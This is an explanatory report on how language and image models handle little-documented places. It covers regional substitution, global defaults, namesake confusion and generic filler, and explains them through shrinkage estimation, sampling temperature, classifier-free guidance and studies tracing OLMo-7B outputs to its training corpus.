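# Do Generative Models Fill Gaps in Local Knowledge with Regional Features?

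## What counts as filling a gap with regional features

Virginia Tech published pictures of its home town, Blacksburg, Virginia, made by the image generator DALL·E 2. They show small, rolling mountains like those around the real town, but they lack Hokie Stone, the dolomite that belongs on the university buildings and that Cardinal News' *Tech Briefs* (2026) called characteristic of the place.

When asked about a small town or a little-documented country, text and image generators can produce output that suits the wider area but gets the place itself wrong. The model may be borrowing from better-documented places nearby, but a wrong detail can also come from a worldwide default, another place with the same name, or stock content that would fit anywhere. These can look alike in a single output, and the first step in telling them apart is to define a place-specific detail. It is a feature true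 of one locale and not of its surroundings in general, such as Hokie Stone in Blacksburg or a festival dish that only one town cooks. The mountains around Blacksburg do not qualify, since many towns in western Virginia have them.

### From a place name to an output

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next at each point in a very large collection of documents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this stage as density estimation, in which the model's distribution over texts should come as close as possible to the one behind the training documents. Further training then turns the model into one that answers questions. Given a prompt, the program computes a probability for every possible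 next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer is therefore one sample from the model's estimate of *P*(output | prompt), the probability of each output given the prompt.

A place cue is a few words in the prompt that name a location. Like the rest of the prompt, it works only by making some continuations more likely and others less likely. Suppose the prompt ends "the university buildings in Blacksburg are faced with". If Hokie Stone appeared many times in the model's training data, the model will give it a good deal of probability. If it appeared only twice, the model will probably spread the probability over brick and limestone.

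Text-to-image diffusion models learn from captioned pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, while a numerical encoding of the prompt steers each step towards pictures with similar captions. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so here too the output is a sample from a distribution conditioned on the prompt. For little-documented places, it matters a great deal that this process always produces an image, even when the prompt contains a term the model has no material for, as Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*.

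Many commercial systems combine a language model with an image model. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, asked OpenAI's system to "Generate an image of Vienna." The language model GPT-4o first rewrote the request into a paragraph naming St. Stephen's Cathedral and the Vienna State Opera, then passed it to the image model, which drew both in one view, although no real viewpoint in Vienna shows them together like that. So a wrong building in a picture of a small town may come from either the language model or the image model, and a viewer can't tell which from the picture alone.

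Because outputs are samples, one picture or answer is weak evidence about a model. Liu and colleagues ran 30 separate sessions per model for Vienna alone. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, drew 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures. Other researchers turn the randomness off, so the model always picks the most likely next token. That makes a study easier to repeat, but it also hides any correct local detail with a real but lower probability.

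Representation means how much material about a place the training data contains. Li and colleagues could count it directly because they studied OLMo-7B, a language model whose developers published its training text. Most developers don't, so researchers need a proxy. *CityBench* (2024), a set of tests of language models on urban tasks, used the number of Google search entries and Wikipedia entries for each city. Counts like these probably overstate how much relevant material a model has for a given question, since a college town can have thousands of pages about its football team and hardly any about its building stone.

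A regional prior is what a model expects of a place based on its wider region or similar places, before any knowledge of the place itself. Let *P*(feature | town) be the model's distribution over, say, building materials in one town, and *P*(feature | region) its distribution over materials in that part of the country. The model fills a gap with the regional prior when it uses *P*(feature | region) in place of *P*(feature | town). This can be reasonable. People reason the same way about unfamiliar towns, and the prior may well have supplied Blacksburg's mountains, which are correct. But it can mislead when the town differs from its region.

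### One question, six outcomes

Sydney, Nova Scotia, is a town of about 30,000 people on Cape Breton Island in eastern Canada, and far less has been written about it than about Halifax, the provincial capital. A giant fiddle stands on Sydney's waterfront in honour of the island's music. The answers below are invented examples of what a model might say when asked what landmark stands there, though a large current model may well get this one right. The last column gives a simple check, which is to ask the same question about other towns and see whether the answer changes.

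| Outcome | Possible answer | What happens when the town changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detail | A giant fiddle | The answer changes with the town |
| Regional substitution | A lighthouse on bare granite, as at Peggy's Cove near Halifax | The answer stays for other towns in Nova Scotia and disappears elsewhere |
| Global default | An amusement pier, as at Santa Monica in California | The answer stays for towns in Chile or Korea |
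| Namesake substitution | The Opera House, as in Sydney, Australia | The answer disappears once the town has another name, even a town next door |
| Generic filler | A boardwalk with benches and boats | The answer stays nearly everywhere, and is true nearly everywhere |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | The answer should become commoner as towns become more obscure |

Regional substitution means replacing a missing place-specific detail with one that is true of a better-represented nearby or similar place. Li and colleagues found a clear example in clothing, where OLMo-7B firmly associated the kimono with Japan and also produced it for Korea.

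A global default is a country or culture that a model falls back on regardless of which place a question is about. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models for such a default. They asked, in 12 languages, questions whose answers differ by country, without naming a country. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date for the US Constitution. In languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of outputs on average, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence. The correction for coincidence matters because local and US answers sometimes match. The legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so "21" in reply to an Indonesian question could be local knowledge or an American default. In most of the excess cases, the model listed the US answer beside the local one or preferred it among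 several valid answers. In 6.5% of responses, the US answer replaced the local one entirely.

The definition should not specify the United States, though. Liu and colleagues note that models tend to answer Canada or Japan when simply asked to name a country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how often a model's answers on subjective matters change when the user adds a phrase saying where they are from. A low rate suggests that the model's answers already leaned towards that country. The US did not have the lowest rate for any model, and for two models it was the most alien culture by at least one measure. The confidence intervals are wide, and taste differs from factual matters such as voltage or tax dates. Still, a study that counts only American answers will miss some defaults.

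Namesake substitution takes features from another place or thing with a similar name, and there are many opportunities for it. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (Horde-Vo, Duckham and He, 2026) says that any place name is ambiguous and gives Sydney as an example. Programs that work out which place a text means have traditionally looked names up in a gazetteer, a structured index of places. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He also asked a text encoder, a model that turns words into numbers for searching, for places related to Australia. Its ten best matches included Austria, apparently because of the similar spelling, and Nelson in New Zealand, which seems more like a confusion of neighbouring countries. Both outranked every major Australian city. Image models can also merge two meanings of a word. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) shows an image made from the single word "beetle", in which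 something very like a Volkswagen has the body of an insect.

Generic filler is content so common that it fits almost anywhere. Li and colleagues' working definition, which they call diffuse association, is an item, such as rice or shirts, that the model produces for at least half of the 110 cultures and that has no special tie to any of them in the training text. Image models also produce generic filler. Simonen and colleagues gave the image generator Midjourney the word "pagpag", which is Tagalog for a dish made from scavenged leftovers. They describe results such as a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face, one of a small stock of images that Midjourney returns for many unrelated prompts.

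Some answers don't fit clearly into one category. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural errors that native speakers marked in model-written text, gives the example of a story set in Bangladesh whose character goes to a coffee shop, where any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. We can't tell from one story whether the coffee shop is filler or a Western default. The table's last column could help a little, since a coffee shop that appears in every country's stories is at least not regional.

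A language model can abstain, meaning it can decline to answer or say that it does not know, but a standard image model cannot. An answer can also fall between abstention and a specific claim. Granularity is how specific an answer is, and Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date. For Sydney, Nova Scotia, "something to do with Cape Breton's music" would be vaguer than the fiddle but still true. A marking scheme that accepts only the exact landmark would mark that answer wrong, just as it would the Opera House.

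### Stereotype and omission

Stereotypes and inaccuracies are related problems that often appear in the same studies. A stereotype, or cliché, is a feature that a model overuses, and it may be true. Fiddles in every picture of Sydney would be a stereotype even though the detail is correct for the place. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), which built a list of error types from Indian readers' comments on model-written stories, separates clichés from cultural inaccuracies for this reason. Its example of an inaccuracy is a story that serves khakhra, a ready-to-eat Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast. A feature can be both false and overused, so the kimono in Korea could be a substitution and a cliché at once.

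Omission is when a model never mentions a place. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, collected 280 travel recommendations from a language model. The model never mentioned eight of the world's sub-regions, including Central Asia and the Caribbean, and the only Northern European city it recommended was London. This is a serious finding about visibility, but it isn't evidence of gap-filling, because nobody had asked about Oslo and the model did not replace facts about Oslo with facts about London. Low representation may lie behind both omission and gap-filling.

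### What would show regional substitution

A claim that a model fills gaps from the region needs three things to hold together:

1. The wrong detail is true of some other identifiable place.
2. That place is near the one in the question or similar to it, and better represented in the training data.
3. Errors of this kind become more frequent as the representation of the place in the question falls.

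*Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) found errors close to what regional substitution predicts, but they do not fully establish it. The study had eight language models adapt dishes to different countries and checked which country the recipe titles named. Even when the prompt gave the country, 15 to 40% of the titles named the wrong one. Most of the errors stayed within a region and favored popular cuisines, with Morocco in place of Tunisia and China in place of Taiwan. However, the study measured popularity by the number of recipes in the collection it used, not in the models' training data. The models also replaced Japan with China, even though Japan is well documented. And a title that wrongly names Morocco does not establish that the recipe itself is Moroccan.

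Errors can also look regional by chance. If half the countries in a test are European, random errors will often swap one European country for another. A fair comparison measures how often wrong answers match a neighbour and how often they match an equally famous place far away. Only the difference between these rates is evidence that the model fills gaps with regional features.

A low accuracy score doesn't show whether a model fills gaps with regional features. Imagine two models that each answer 40 of 100 questions about small towns correctly. In most of its 60 failures, one gives the answer for the nearest large city, while the other mostly writes "rice" and "shirt". Their scores are the same, but they might need different remedies. Accuracy gaps between groups of countries have the same limitation. In *The Culture Within* (2026), free-form answers from three language models matched documented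 norms more often for five English-speaking countries than for 70 others, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points. The paper concludes that the models treat Anglophone norms as the default. That may be right, but the gap alone would look much the same if the wrong answers for the other countries were filler like "rice" and "shirt".

The same paper gives a reason to use the word "gap" carefully. When a model had picked the right answer from a list of options, its free-form answer matched the documented norm in only 65 to 81% of cases, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, the model had evidently learned something from its training data but did not use it in the free-form answer. More documents about the country might do little to fix such errors.

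### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers all three parts of the test. Theory gives reasons why a model trained as described above would fall back on regional features, and predicts where this should happen most. Counts of training documents measure representation directly, but only for the few models with published training data. Automated comparison of generated images shows which places look alike in them. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) found that images from two open models tend to group by regional proximity, which fits a regional prior, but neighbouring towns also look alike in reality.

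Resident raters, who judge outputs about a place they live in or come from, can notice that a building stone is missing but may not know which other town the replacement came from. Question sets written with local people are better at identifying the source of a substitution if researchers keep the wrong answers as well as the scores. Experiments on model internals look for other places that appear in a model's intermediate layers before it answers. *CulTrace* (2025) found that when the language model Llama-8b worked on questions about Greece, the wrong cultures that appeared most often in those layers were Japan, Italy, Spain, the US and the UK. Italy and Spain are Greece's Mediterranean neighbours, but proximity cannot explain the other three. Trials that supply local knowledge come closest to testing the cause, because a substitution that persists after the model is given the right facts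 was not simply filling a gap. Studies of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement is right, instead test whether a person who has never been to Sydney could tell from the answer that the lighthouse was a guess.

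## Why a trained model would fall back on the region

### Borrowing from the region

When the training data contain plenty about a town, a model can predict text and pictures about it well by learning the town's own features. But the data contain much less about most places. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web-scale training text as following a steep power law, in which a few topics appear very often and most knowledge appears rarely. For a town with hardly any material, a model will usually predict better by relying on the region's features, and statisticians have worked out how much it should rely on them.

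Suppose a learner has to predict whether the next photo of a town will show a slate roof. It has five photos of the town, and four show slate, a local share of 80%. Across the region the share is 20%. Five photos are weak evidence, because if someone took five photos in each of 1,000 towns where 20% of roofs are slate, about seven towns would produce four or five slate roofs by chance. A learner that relied on the photos alone would greatly overestimate the share of slate roofs in all seven.

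The usual solution is a weighted average called a shrinkage estimate, because it shrinks the local figure towards the regional one:

estimate = (*n* × local share + *k* × regional share) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of local photos, and *k* acts like a number of imaginary photos of a typical town in the region. If four of five local photos show slate and *k* = 20, the learner should give the next photo a (5 × 80% + 20 × 20%) / 25 = 32% chance of showing slate. If the local share stayed at 80%, the estimate would rise to 50% with 20 local photos, 70% with 100 and 78% with 500. With no local photos, it would be the regional 20%.

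The right value of *k* depends on how much the towns in the region differ. A value of 20 suits a region where most towns lie within about 9 percentage points of the regional share. If the typical spread were 23 points, *k* would be 2, and the estimate from the same five photos would be 63%. The regional share should therefore influence estimates most for features that vary little from town to town.

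Shrinkage gives the smallest error on average, though not for every town, because ordinary towns far outnumber exceptional ones. Where the true share is 20%, the share in five photos is typically off by about 18 points, and the shrinkage estimate is off by less than 4. Where the true share is 80%, the photos are still off by about 18 points, but the shrinkage estimate is off by about 48. Place-specific details are by definition exceptions, so this method gets them wrong, and a learner that makes the best possible use of its data can still give ordinary roofs to the one town famous for slate.

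The formula describes what the best predictor would do. A neural network has no built-in rule for shrinking its estimates and no setting for *k*, but training moves it towards better prediction, so it could learn to do something similar. Experiments are needed to check whether it does.

### The same problem in official statistics

Government statisticians openly use regional data to improve local estimates. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, explain that agencies usually design a survey to be accurate for a large area such as a state, then have to use the same data to produce estimates for its counties. Early methods shrank each county's average towards the state average, and later ones shrink it towards a prediction from administrative records. Datta and Ghosh prove that, under the standard assumptions and with known variances, the weighted average of the county's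 own average and the prediction has the lowest mean squared error of any linear unbiased predictor.

The US Census Bureau's *Estimation Strategy* (2021) describes how this works for poverty figures. One-year survey estimates are mainly available for counties of more than 65,000 people, about 26% of all counties. To cover the rest, the Bureau combines each county's survey figure with a prediction from sources such as tax returns and counts of people receiving food assistance. The weight on the prediction is the survey figure's sampling variance divided by its total variance. Because sampling variance is inversely proportional to sample size, this weight has the form *k* / (*n* + *k*). According to the Census Bureau's *2010 - 2024 County-Level Estimation Details* (2025), the prediction gets all the weight when a county's sample contains no poor children.

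Unlike a chatbot, the Bureau publishes a 90% confidence interval with each estimate that covers both survey and model uncertainty. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, give the main part of the error as *AD* / (*A* + *D*), where *A* is the variance between areas and *D* is the sampling variance of the area's own figure. This grows toward *A* as local data thin out. A thinly sampled county therefore gets a wider interval than a well-sampled one, but a narrower one than its survey figure alone would give. In the roof example, five photos give 32% with a 90% interval from roughly 18% to 48%, while 500 photos give 78%, plus or minus about 3 points.

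The interval can still be wrong for an exceptional town, since 18% to 48% leaves out the true 80%. Bhadra and Polson observe that the standard method "cannot tell a genuinely deviant area from a noisy one". They favour the horseshoe prior, which assumes that most areas are ordinary and a few are very unusual, so an area with strong evidence of its own is shrunk very little. On Scottish lip cancer data, smoothing each district towards its neighbours gave the best predictions for held-out districts, but the horseshoe method picked out exceptional districts that smoothing had suppressed. A good learner therefore doesn't have to smooth away every unusual town, and it isn't obvious which of the two methods a neural network resembles more.

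### How sampling hides the spread

A reader sees one sampled answer, not the 32%, and the wording doesn't show how likely that answer was. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5 to brick, 0.3 to limestone and 0.2 to Hokie Stone for the university buildings in Blacksburg. Half the time it will write that they are brick, in the same sentence it would use if the probability were 0.99.

A setting called temperature often makes the draw more lopsided. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. At a temperature of 1/3, it cubes the three probabilities to get 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, then divides by their total, 0.16, to get about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Hokie Stone drops from one answer in five to one in twenty, and brick comes up so often that a reader could mistake a weak expectation for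 a fact. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of brick approaches 1.

*Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) shows that any temperature below 1 reduces entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Other common settings remove unlikely answers entirely. Nucleus sampling, for instance, keeps options in order of likelihood until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.75, it would keep brick and limestone and drop Hokie Stone.

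Shrinkage and sampling can compound each other. If 80% of a town's roofs are slate but a model gives slate a 32% chance and one other material 68%, sampling at a temperature of 1/3 lowers slate's chance to about 9%. A low temperature exaggerates whichever answer is ahead, so it doesn't always favour the region. A model that had correctly learned the 80% would produce slate about 98% of the time, overusing a true local detail.

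### Guidance in image models

An image diffusion model has no short list of next words whose probabilities a program could cube. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, note that the obvious equivalents, such as adding less noise during generation, lead to blurry pictures. They proposed a different method, which has become a standard part of image generation. During training, the program randomly drops some of the captions, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a caption and without one. During generation, it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

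guided prediction = (1 + *w*) × prediction with the prompt − *w* × prediction without it

When *w* is 0, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values push the picture away from what the model would draw without a prompt.

Ho and Salimans compare the effect of guidance to sampling at a low temperature, because individual pictures get better while their variety falls. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as concentrating on the dominant kinds of image for a prompt and suppressing the rare ones, even across many pictures. A model may therefore produce ten similar pictures of a small town even if it has learned a much wider range of ways the town could look.

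But guidance also differs from temperature, which depends only on how likely something is given the prompt. Guidance also takes account of how likely it is without the prompt. In an idealised version, the probability of a picture *x* becomes proportional to

*P*(*x* | prompt) × [*P*(*x* | prompt) / *P*(*x*)]^*w*

If the model would give the same three building materials probabilities of 0.5 for brick, 0.45 for limestone and 0.05 for Hokie Stone without a prompt, the new probabilities with *w* = 2 are about 0.13, 0.03 and 0.83. Temperature nearly eliminated Hokie Stone, but here it goes from the least likely material without a prompt to by far the most likely. This happens because Hokie Stone is much more common in pictures of Blacksburg than in pictures generally.

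This only helps if the model has learned to associate Hokie Stone with Blacksburg. If it associates the name with nothing more specific than the Appalachian Mountains, then the prompt adds only Appalachian scenery, and guidance will exaggerate that instead. Pictures of a poorly documented town would therefore likely look like an exaggerated version of its region.

The idealised formula is only a rough guide. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) calls it a popular misconception that guided sampling draws from the distribution the formula describes. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out the exact result for a simplified case, in which the pictures for one prompt form several clusters and the pictures without a prompt form one broad cluster. Guidance magnified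 the features that set each cluster apart. It also skewed the samples towards the picture that the model makes when the starting noise is zero. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large image models, although the skew was limited. So guidance may magnify a distinctive local feature but still make it appear less often, if pictures with that feature lie far from the central picture.

### How training could produce the fallback

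Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that small language models trained on invented biographies learned general patterns before particular facts. Each biography gave a person's birthplace, university, employer and so on. The models first learned how common each value was overall, and at that point predicted about as well as an ideal model that knew nothing about any individual. Their performance then plateaued before they began to learn facts about particular people. The length of this plateau was almost directly proportional to the number of people. When some people appeared more often than others, the least frequent ones held back learning of the whole set.

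This is roughly what shrinkage predicts if we replace the people with towns, since a model with few examples of a town relies on what is common overall. But the invented people had no regions, and the models fell back on the whole population, which is closer to a global default than to a regional prior. Zucchet and colleagues also found that once the models had learned individual facts, they made overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data. A model that followed the shrinkage formula would have predicted the full spread of the overall distribution for these people.

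Another possible source is fine-tuning, when developers train a model further on example questions and answers. Some of those questions will concern things the model has never learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the model can still reduce its training error on these questions by learning what their answers tend to look like. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess", meaning the single distribution of answers that does best across all the unfamiliar examples. They predicted that the model would drift towards the same guess when later given other unfamiliar questions.

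Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They fine-tuned one copy on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly among the four letters, and another on data in which half of those answers were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's answers moved closer to an even split and the second's moved closer to half B and half C. They also taught a copy to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and it did so more often as new questions became more obscure. Another copy was trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, but these were not matched to the unfamiliar questions, and how often it abstained did not vary with familiarity.

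The blind guess doesn't depend on the question, so on its own it would produce a global default or generic filler. It would be regional only if the model recognised part of the question, such as "Nova Scotia" but not "Sydney", and had learned a different guess for each region. Kang and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that a model's answers about an obscure town depend partly on how obscure subjects in general were answered in its fine-tuning examples.

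Knowledge overshadowing is a different mechanism, because the model may have learned the right answer and still not give it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, define one condition in a prompt, *A*, as overshadowing another, *B*, when *P*(answer | *A*, *B*) is about the same as *P*(answer | *A*), as if *B* were missing from the prompt. In an example from their later work, "machine learning" overshadowed "African" when the model Qwen-Chat was asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning and named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

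In one experiment, they fine-tuned five models on questions about where invented events took place, with examples of one kind outnumbering examples of another by between 10 and 100 to 1. The training data always included the correct answers. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to a question of the rare kind, relative to how reliably it gave that answer when it was correct. For Llama 2 7B, this rate rose from 51% at 10 to 1 to 74% at 100 to 1. For GPT-J-6B, it rose from 29% to 76%.

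Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training models from scratch on artificial data. The error rate rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio, so each tenfold increase in the ratio raised it by about the same amount. The error rate also rose with the length of the text that the common and rare examples shared, and with model size. The largest model they trained had 13 billion parameters, so the effect of size may not carry over to today's much larger models, which have learned far more facts.

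Overshadowing could produce either regional or worldwide errors. In a question about a landmark in Sydney, Nova Scotia, the province might overshadow the town, and the answer would be a lighthouse. If "landmark" overshadowed both, the answer could be the Eiffel Tower. Overshadowing and shrinkage also differ on which towns are at risk. Under shrinkage with *k* = 20, a town with 1,000 documents borrows almost nothing. Overshadowing depends on the ratio of document counts, so a city with 100,000 could still overshadow the same town. Zhang and colleagues argue that more dominant knowledge can overshadow even knowledge that isn't rare.

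They also tried to reverse the effect. Their method finds the neglected words in a prompt, computes the model's predictions without those words, and subtracts them from its predictions for the full prompt, much as guidance does in image generation. On their own overshadowing test, the method raised the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 20.8% to 46.8% exactly correct answers. The method adds no information, so the model must already have learned many of the answers it had been getting wrong.

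For very obscure facts, missing knowledge may matter more. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how high the right answer ranked among a model's candidates for the next token when the model was confidently wrong. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, the median rank was 42 for Mistral-7B and 16 for Qwen-8B. The right answer was in the top ten for 31% of Mistral-7B's errors and 43% of Qwen-8B's, but for about a third of Mistral-7B's errors it was outside the top 100. Some of these errors look like crowding out and others like missing knowledge, and the two kinds should respond to different remedies.

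### What the theory predicts

These accounts overlap enough to give four predictions that evidence about real places could contradict.

1. Errors should flow from better- to worse-represented places. Features of Halifax should turn up in answers about Sydney, Nova Scotia, much more often than the reverse. Li and colleagues found borrowing in this direction among cultures in OLMo-7B's output. If the swaps ran equally often both ways, or if the wrong details came from places as obscure as the one in the question, that would count against the theory.

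2. Errors should follow co-occurrence in text rather than distance on a map, because a language model learns which places belong together mainly from documents that mention them together. Li and colleagues propose co-occurrence as the reason why OLMo-7B gives churrasco, a Brazilian style of grilled meat, to Chile, and the hijab, which it had tied to Iran, to Saudi Arabia. They looked closely at only a few cases, though, and in each the two countries are also fairly close on the map. A better test would use places where text and geography point in different directions. French Guiana borders Brazil and Suriname, but much writing about it mentions France. If its wrong details came mostly from Suriname, distance would be the better explanation.

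3. Errors should fade as local data increase. If towns with 50 documents and towns with 5,000 made the same proportion of regional errors, even with equally famous neighbours, neither shrinkage nor overshadowing would explain it. Errors that persist at a high document count are less decisive, since overshadowing allows them when a neighbour is more prominent still.

4. With equal amounts of data, a model should do better on what a town shares with its region than on what sets it apart. It should get Blacksburg's mountains right and its building stone wrong. If it did equally badly on both, it would not be using a regional prior.

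The theory has a weakness that affects all four tests. Shrinkage implies that a learner will fall back on a broader group, but it doesn't specify whether that group is a province, a country, a language or the whole world. Li and colleagues found that OLMo-7B produced far more generic filler than borrowed items, and a defender of the theory could describe that as shrinkage towards the whole world. Someone who chooses the region after seeing the errors can nearly always find one that fits, so for a fair test, researchers have to name the expected source of the errors beforehand.

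## What the training data predicts

If models fill gaps about poorly documented places with features of well-documented ones, the number of training documents about each place should predict which places supply features and which receive them. Li and colleagues checked this for OLMo-7B in its training corpus, Dolma. Their method, MEMOED, takes something the model wrote about a culture and searches for documents the model could have learned it from.

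### Tracing an answer back to documents

Li and colleagues had OLMo-7B continue unfinished texts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They used a similar prompt for what the neighbour was wearing. Another language model then picked out every food or garment in the 300 completions for each culture and topic.

For each item, the researchers searched Dolma for documents that also mention the culture. A document that mentions both is weak evidence of a link, since a long page about world travel might mention both Japan and pizza. A document therefore counts as contributory if it mentions the culture at least as often as all others combined and the item appears within 2,048 tokens of the culture, the most text OLMo-7B could process at once. If it mentions the culture less often than that, but at least half as often as the others combined, the item has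 to appear within two sentences of the culture.

The contribution score is then a simple ratio:

contribution score = contributory documents for the culture / all documents that mention the item

If 1,000 documents mention an item and 300 of them are contributory for Japan, Japan's score is 0.3. Li and colleagues compared the scores of all the cultures for which the model had produced the item. They converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above the average. They classed the item as memorised for a culture if that culture's z-score was at least 2.6, which about one value in 200 would reach in a bell-shaped distribution. Biryani meets this threshold for India, while roast turkey doesn't meet it for any culture.

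The threshold has a drawback for regional food and dress, which neighbouring cultures often share. If two cultures have equally strong claims to an item, neither can reach the threshold of 2.6 unless the model produced the item for at least 16 cultures. For items that the model produced for five or fewer cultures, Li and colleagues chose the highest scorer, provided its score was above 1/110. The method therefore tends to assign a shared dish to one culture and make the others look like borrowers.

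### What OLMo-7B produced

Li and colleagues sorted the items into four kinds. The shares are averages over the 110 cultures.

| Kind of item | Example | Clothing responses | Food responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised for the culture in the prompt | Kimono for Japan | 0.8% | 4% |
| Memorised for another culture | Kimono for Korea, biryani for Pakistan, churrasco for Chile | 4% | 11% |
| Vaguer version of a memorised item | "Robe", from kimono | 3% | 5% |
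| Generic filler | T-shirt, rice | 91% | 79% |

Filler is by far the largest category, even though it consists of few different items. Only 98 of the 2,370 foods were filler, but the model produced them repeatedly. Nearly all the filler garments appear at least 1,000 times as often in Dolma as the memorised ones, which is consistent with knowledge overshadowing.

The prompt also encourages filler, since a neighbour from almost anywhere probably wears a shirt. Even for the United States, one of the best-documented cultures in Dolma, 96% of the clothing responses were filler. The 91% therefore partly reflects the question, and asking about a town's own festival dish would leave less room for generic answers such as rice. Even so, OLMo-7B clearly didn't name a neighbouring culture's clothing whenever it lacked a local example.

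When the model named something distinctive, MEMOED usually assigned it to another culture. There were about five borrowed garments for each memorised one, and nearly three borrowed foods for each memorised food. These are averages, and the results varied widely between cultures. Memorised foods made up 42% of the responses for Mexico and none for Trinidad, and 21% of the clothing responses for Yemen were borrowed.

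But a borrowed item isn't always wrong. Biryani is everyday food in Pakistan, many Saudi women wear the hijab, and in Chile a churrasco is a beef sandwich. Of the paper's main examples, only the Korean kimono is clearly a substitution. Li and colleagues measured which culture had the strongest documented association with an item, not whether the answer was false, so the 4% and 11% probably overstate how often the model gave one culture a feature that belongs only to another.

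### Who lends and who borrows

Borrowing goes in the direction the theory predicts. Li and colleagues compared cultures using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The more documents Dolma contained about a culture's clothing, the more often its garments appeared in answers about other cultures (0.76), and the same was true of food (0.72). Cultures with fewer food documents also had a larger share of borrowed food in answers about them (−0.52), but for clothing that correlation was close to zero (−0.10).

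These correlations don't establish that the borrowing was regional. Models have memorised more items from well-documented cultures, with correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, so a model that borrowed at random from everything it had memorised would also borrow mostly from those cultures.

To find out why the clothing figure was weak, Li and colleagues removed one culture at a time and listed the ten whose removal changed the result most. Six of the ten, including Zambia, Macau and Nicaragua, borrowed mainly from the United States, though American items made up no more than 1% of their responses. Egypt and Saudi Arabia borrowed mainly from Iran, and Andorra and Hong Kong from France. Andorra borders France, and Iran lies across the Gulf from Saudi Arabia, but Zambia's American clothes look more like a global default.

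### Co-occurrence as the route

Li and colleagues tested their co-occurrence explanation on four items: the kimono, the hijab, biryani and churrasco. For each pair of cultures, they collected relevant documents that named both cultures and the item, then extracted keywords with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Documents linking the kimono, Japan and South Korea were about fashion, art, traditional clothing and weddings. Those linking the hijab, Iran and Saudi Arabia were about women's rights, religion and government. A model trained on many pages about Asian wedding dress could learn to predict "kimono" near the word "Korean".

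This route doesn't have to lead to features from the same region. OLMo-7B also produced the kimono for Italy and Kenya, and the shared documents were largely about fashion, design and travel. For El Salvador, the keywords included "martial", "arts", "dell" and "laptop", which suggests pages that list many unrelated things.

The evidence for this route is thin, because Li and colleagues looked only at pairs where borrowing had occurred. Most pairs of countries probably share some pages about food or fashion. Showing that co-occurrence matters would require comparing these pairs with others that share as many documents but don't borrow. *CulTrace* supports a regional route in a different way, since the models it examined often arrived at a broad region before a particular culture.

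### Where the training material comes from

For image models, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, measured representation from captions. They sampled up to a million captions for each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, kitchens and flags, from three large English collections. A language model found the place names and matched them to countries with the help of a gazetteer. A separate classifier removed pictures that didn't show the subject.

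The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that named a place, while Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. At those rates, 100,000 such captions would include about 70 from an average African country, to cover all its towns.

Countries with larger economies appeared more often in the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Houses were an exception, with a correlation of only 0.28 in Re-LAION2B-en, the collection that Basu and colleagues studied most closely. Even so, nearly half of countries had less than two-thirds of the house pictures that their share of the world's houses would justify.

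More than half of all captions named no place, as did over 80% of those for kitchens and living rooms. A photo of a kitchen in Sydney, Nova Scotia, may well be in the training data, but if the caption doesn't name the town, a model can learn very little about Sydney from the photo. It may only contribute to how the model depicts an ordinary kitchen.

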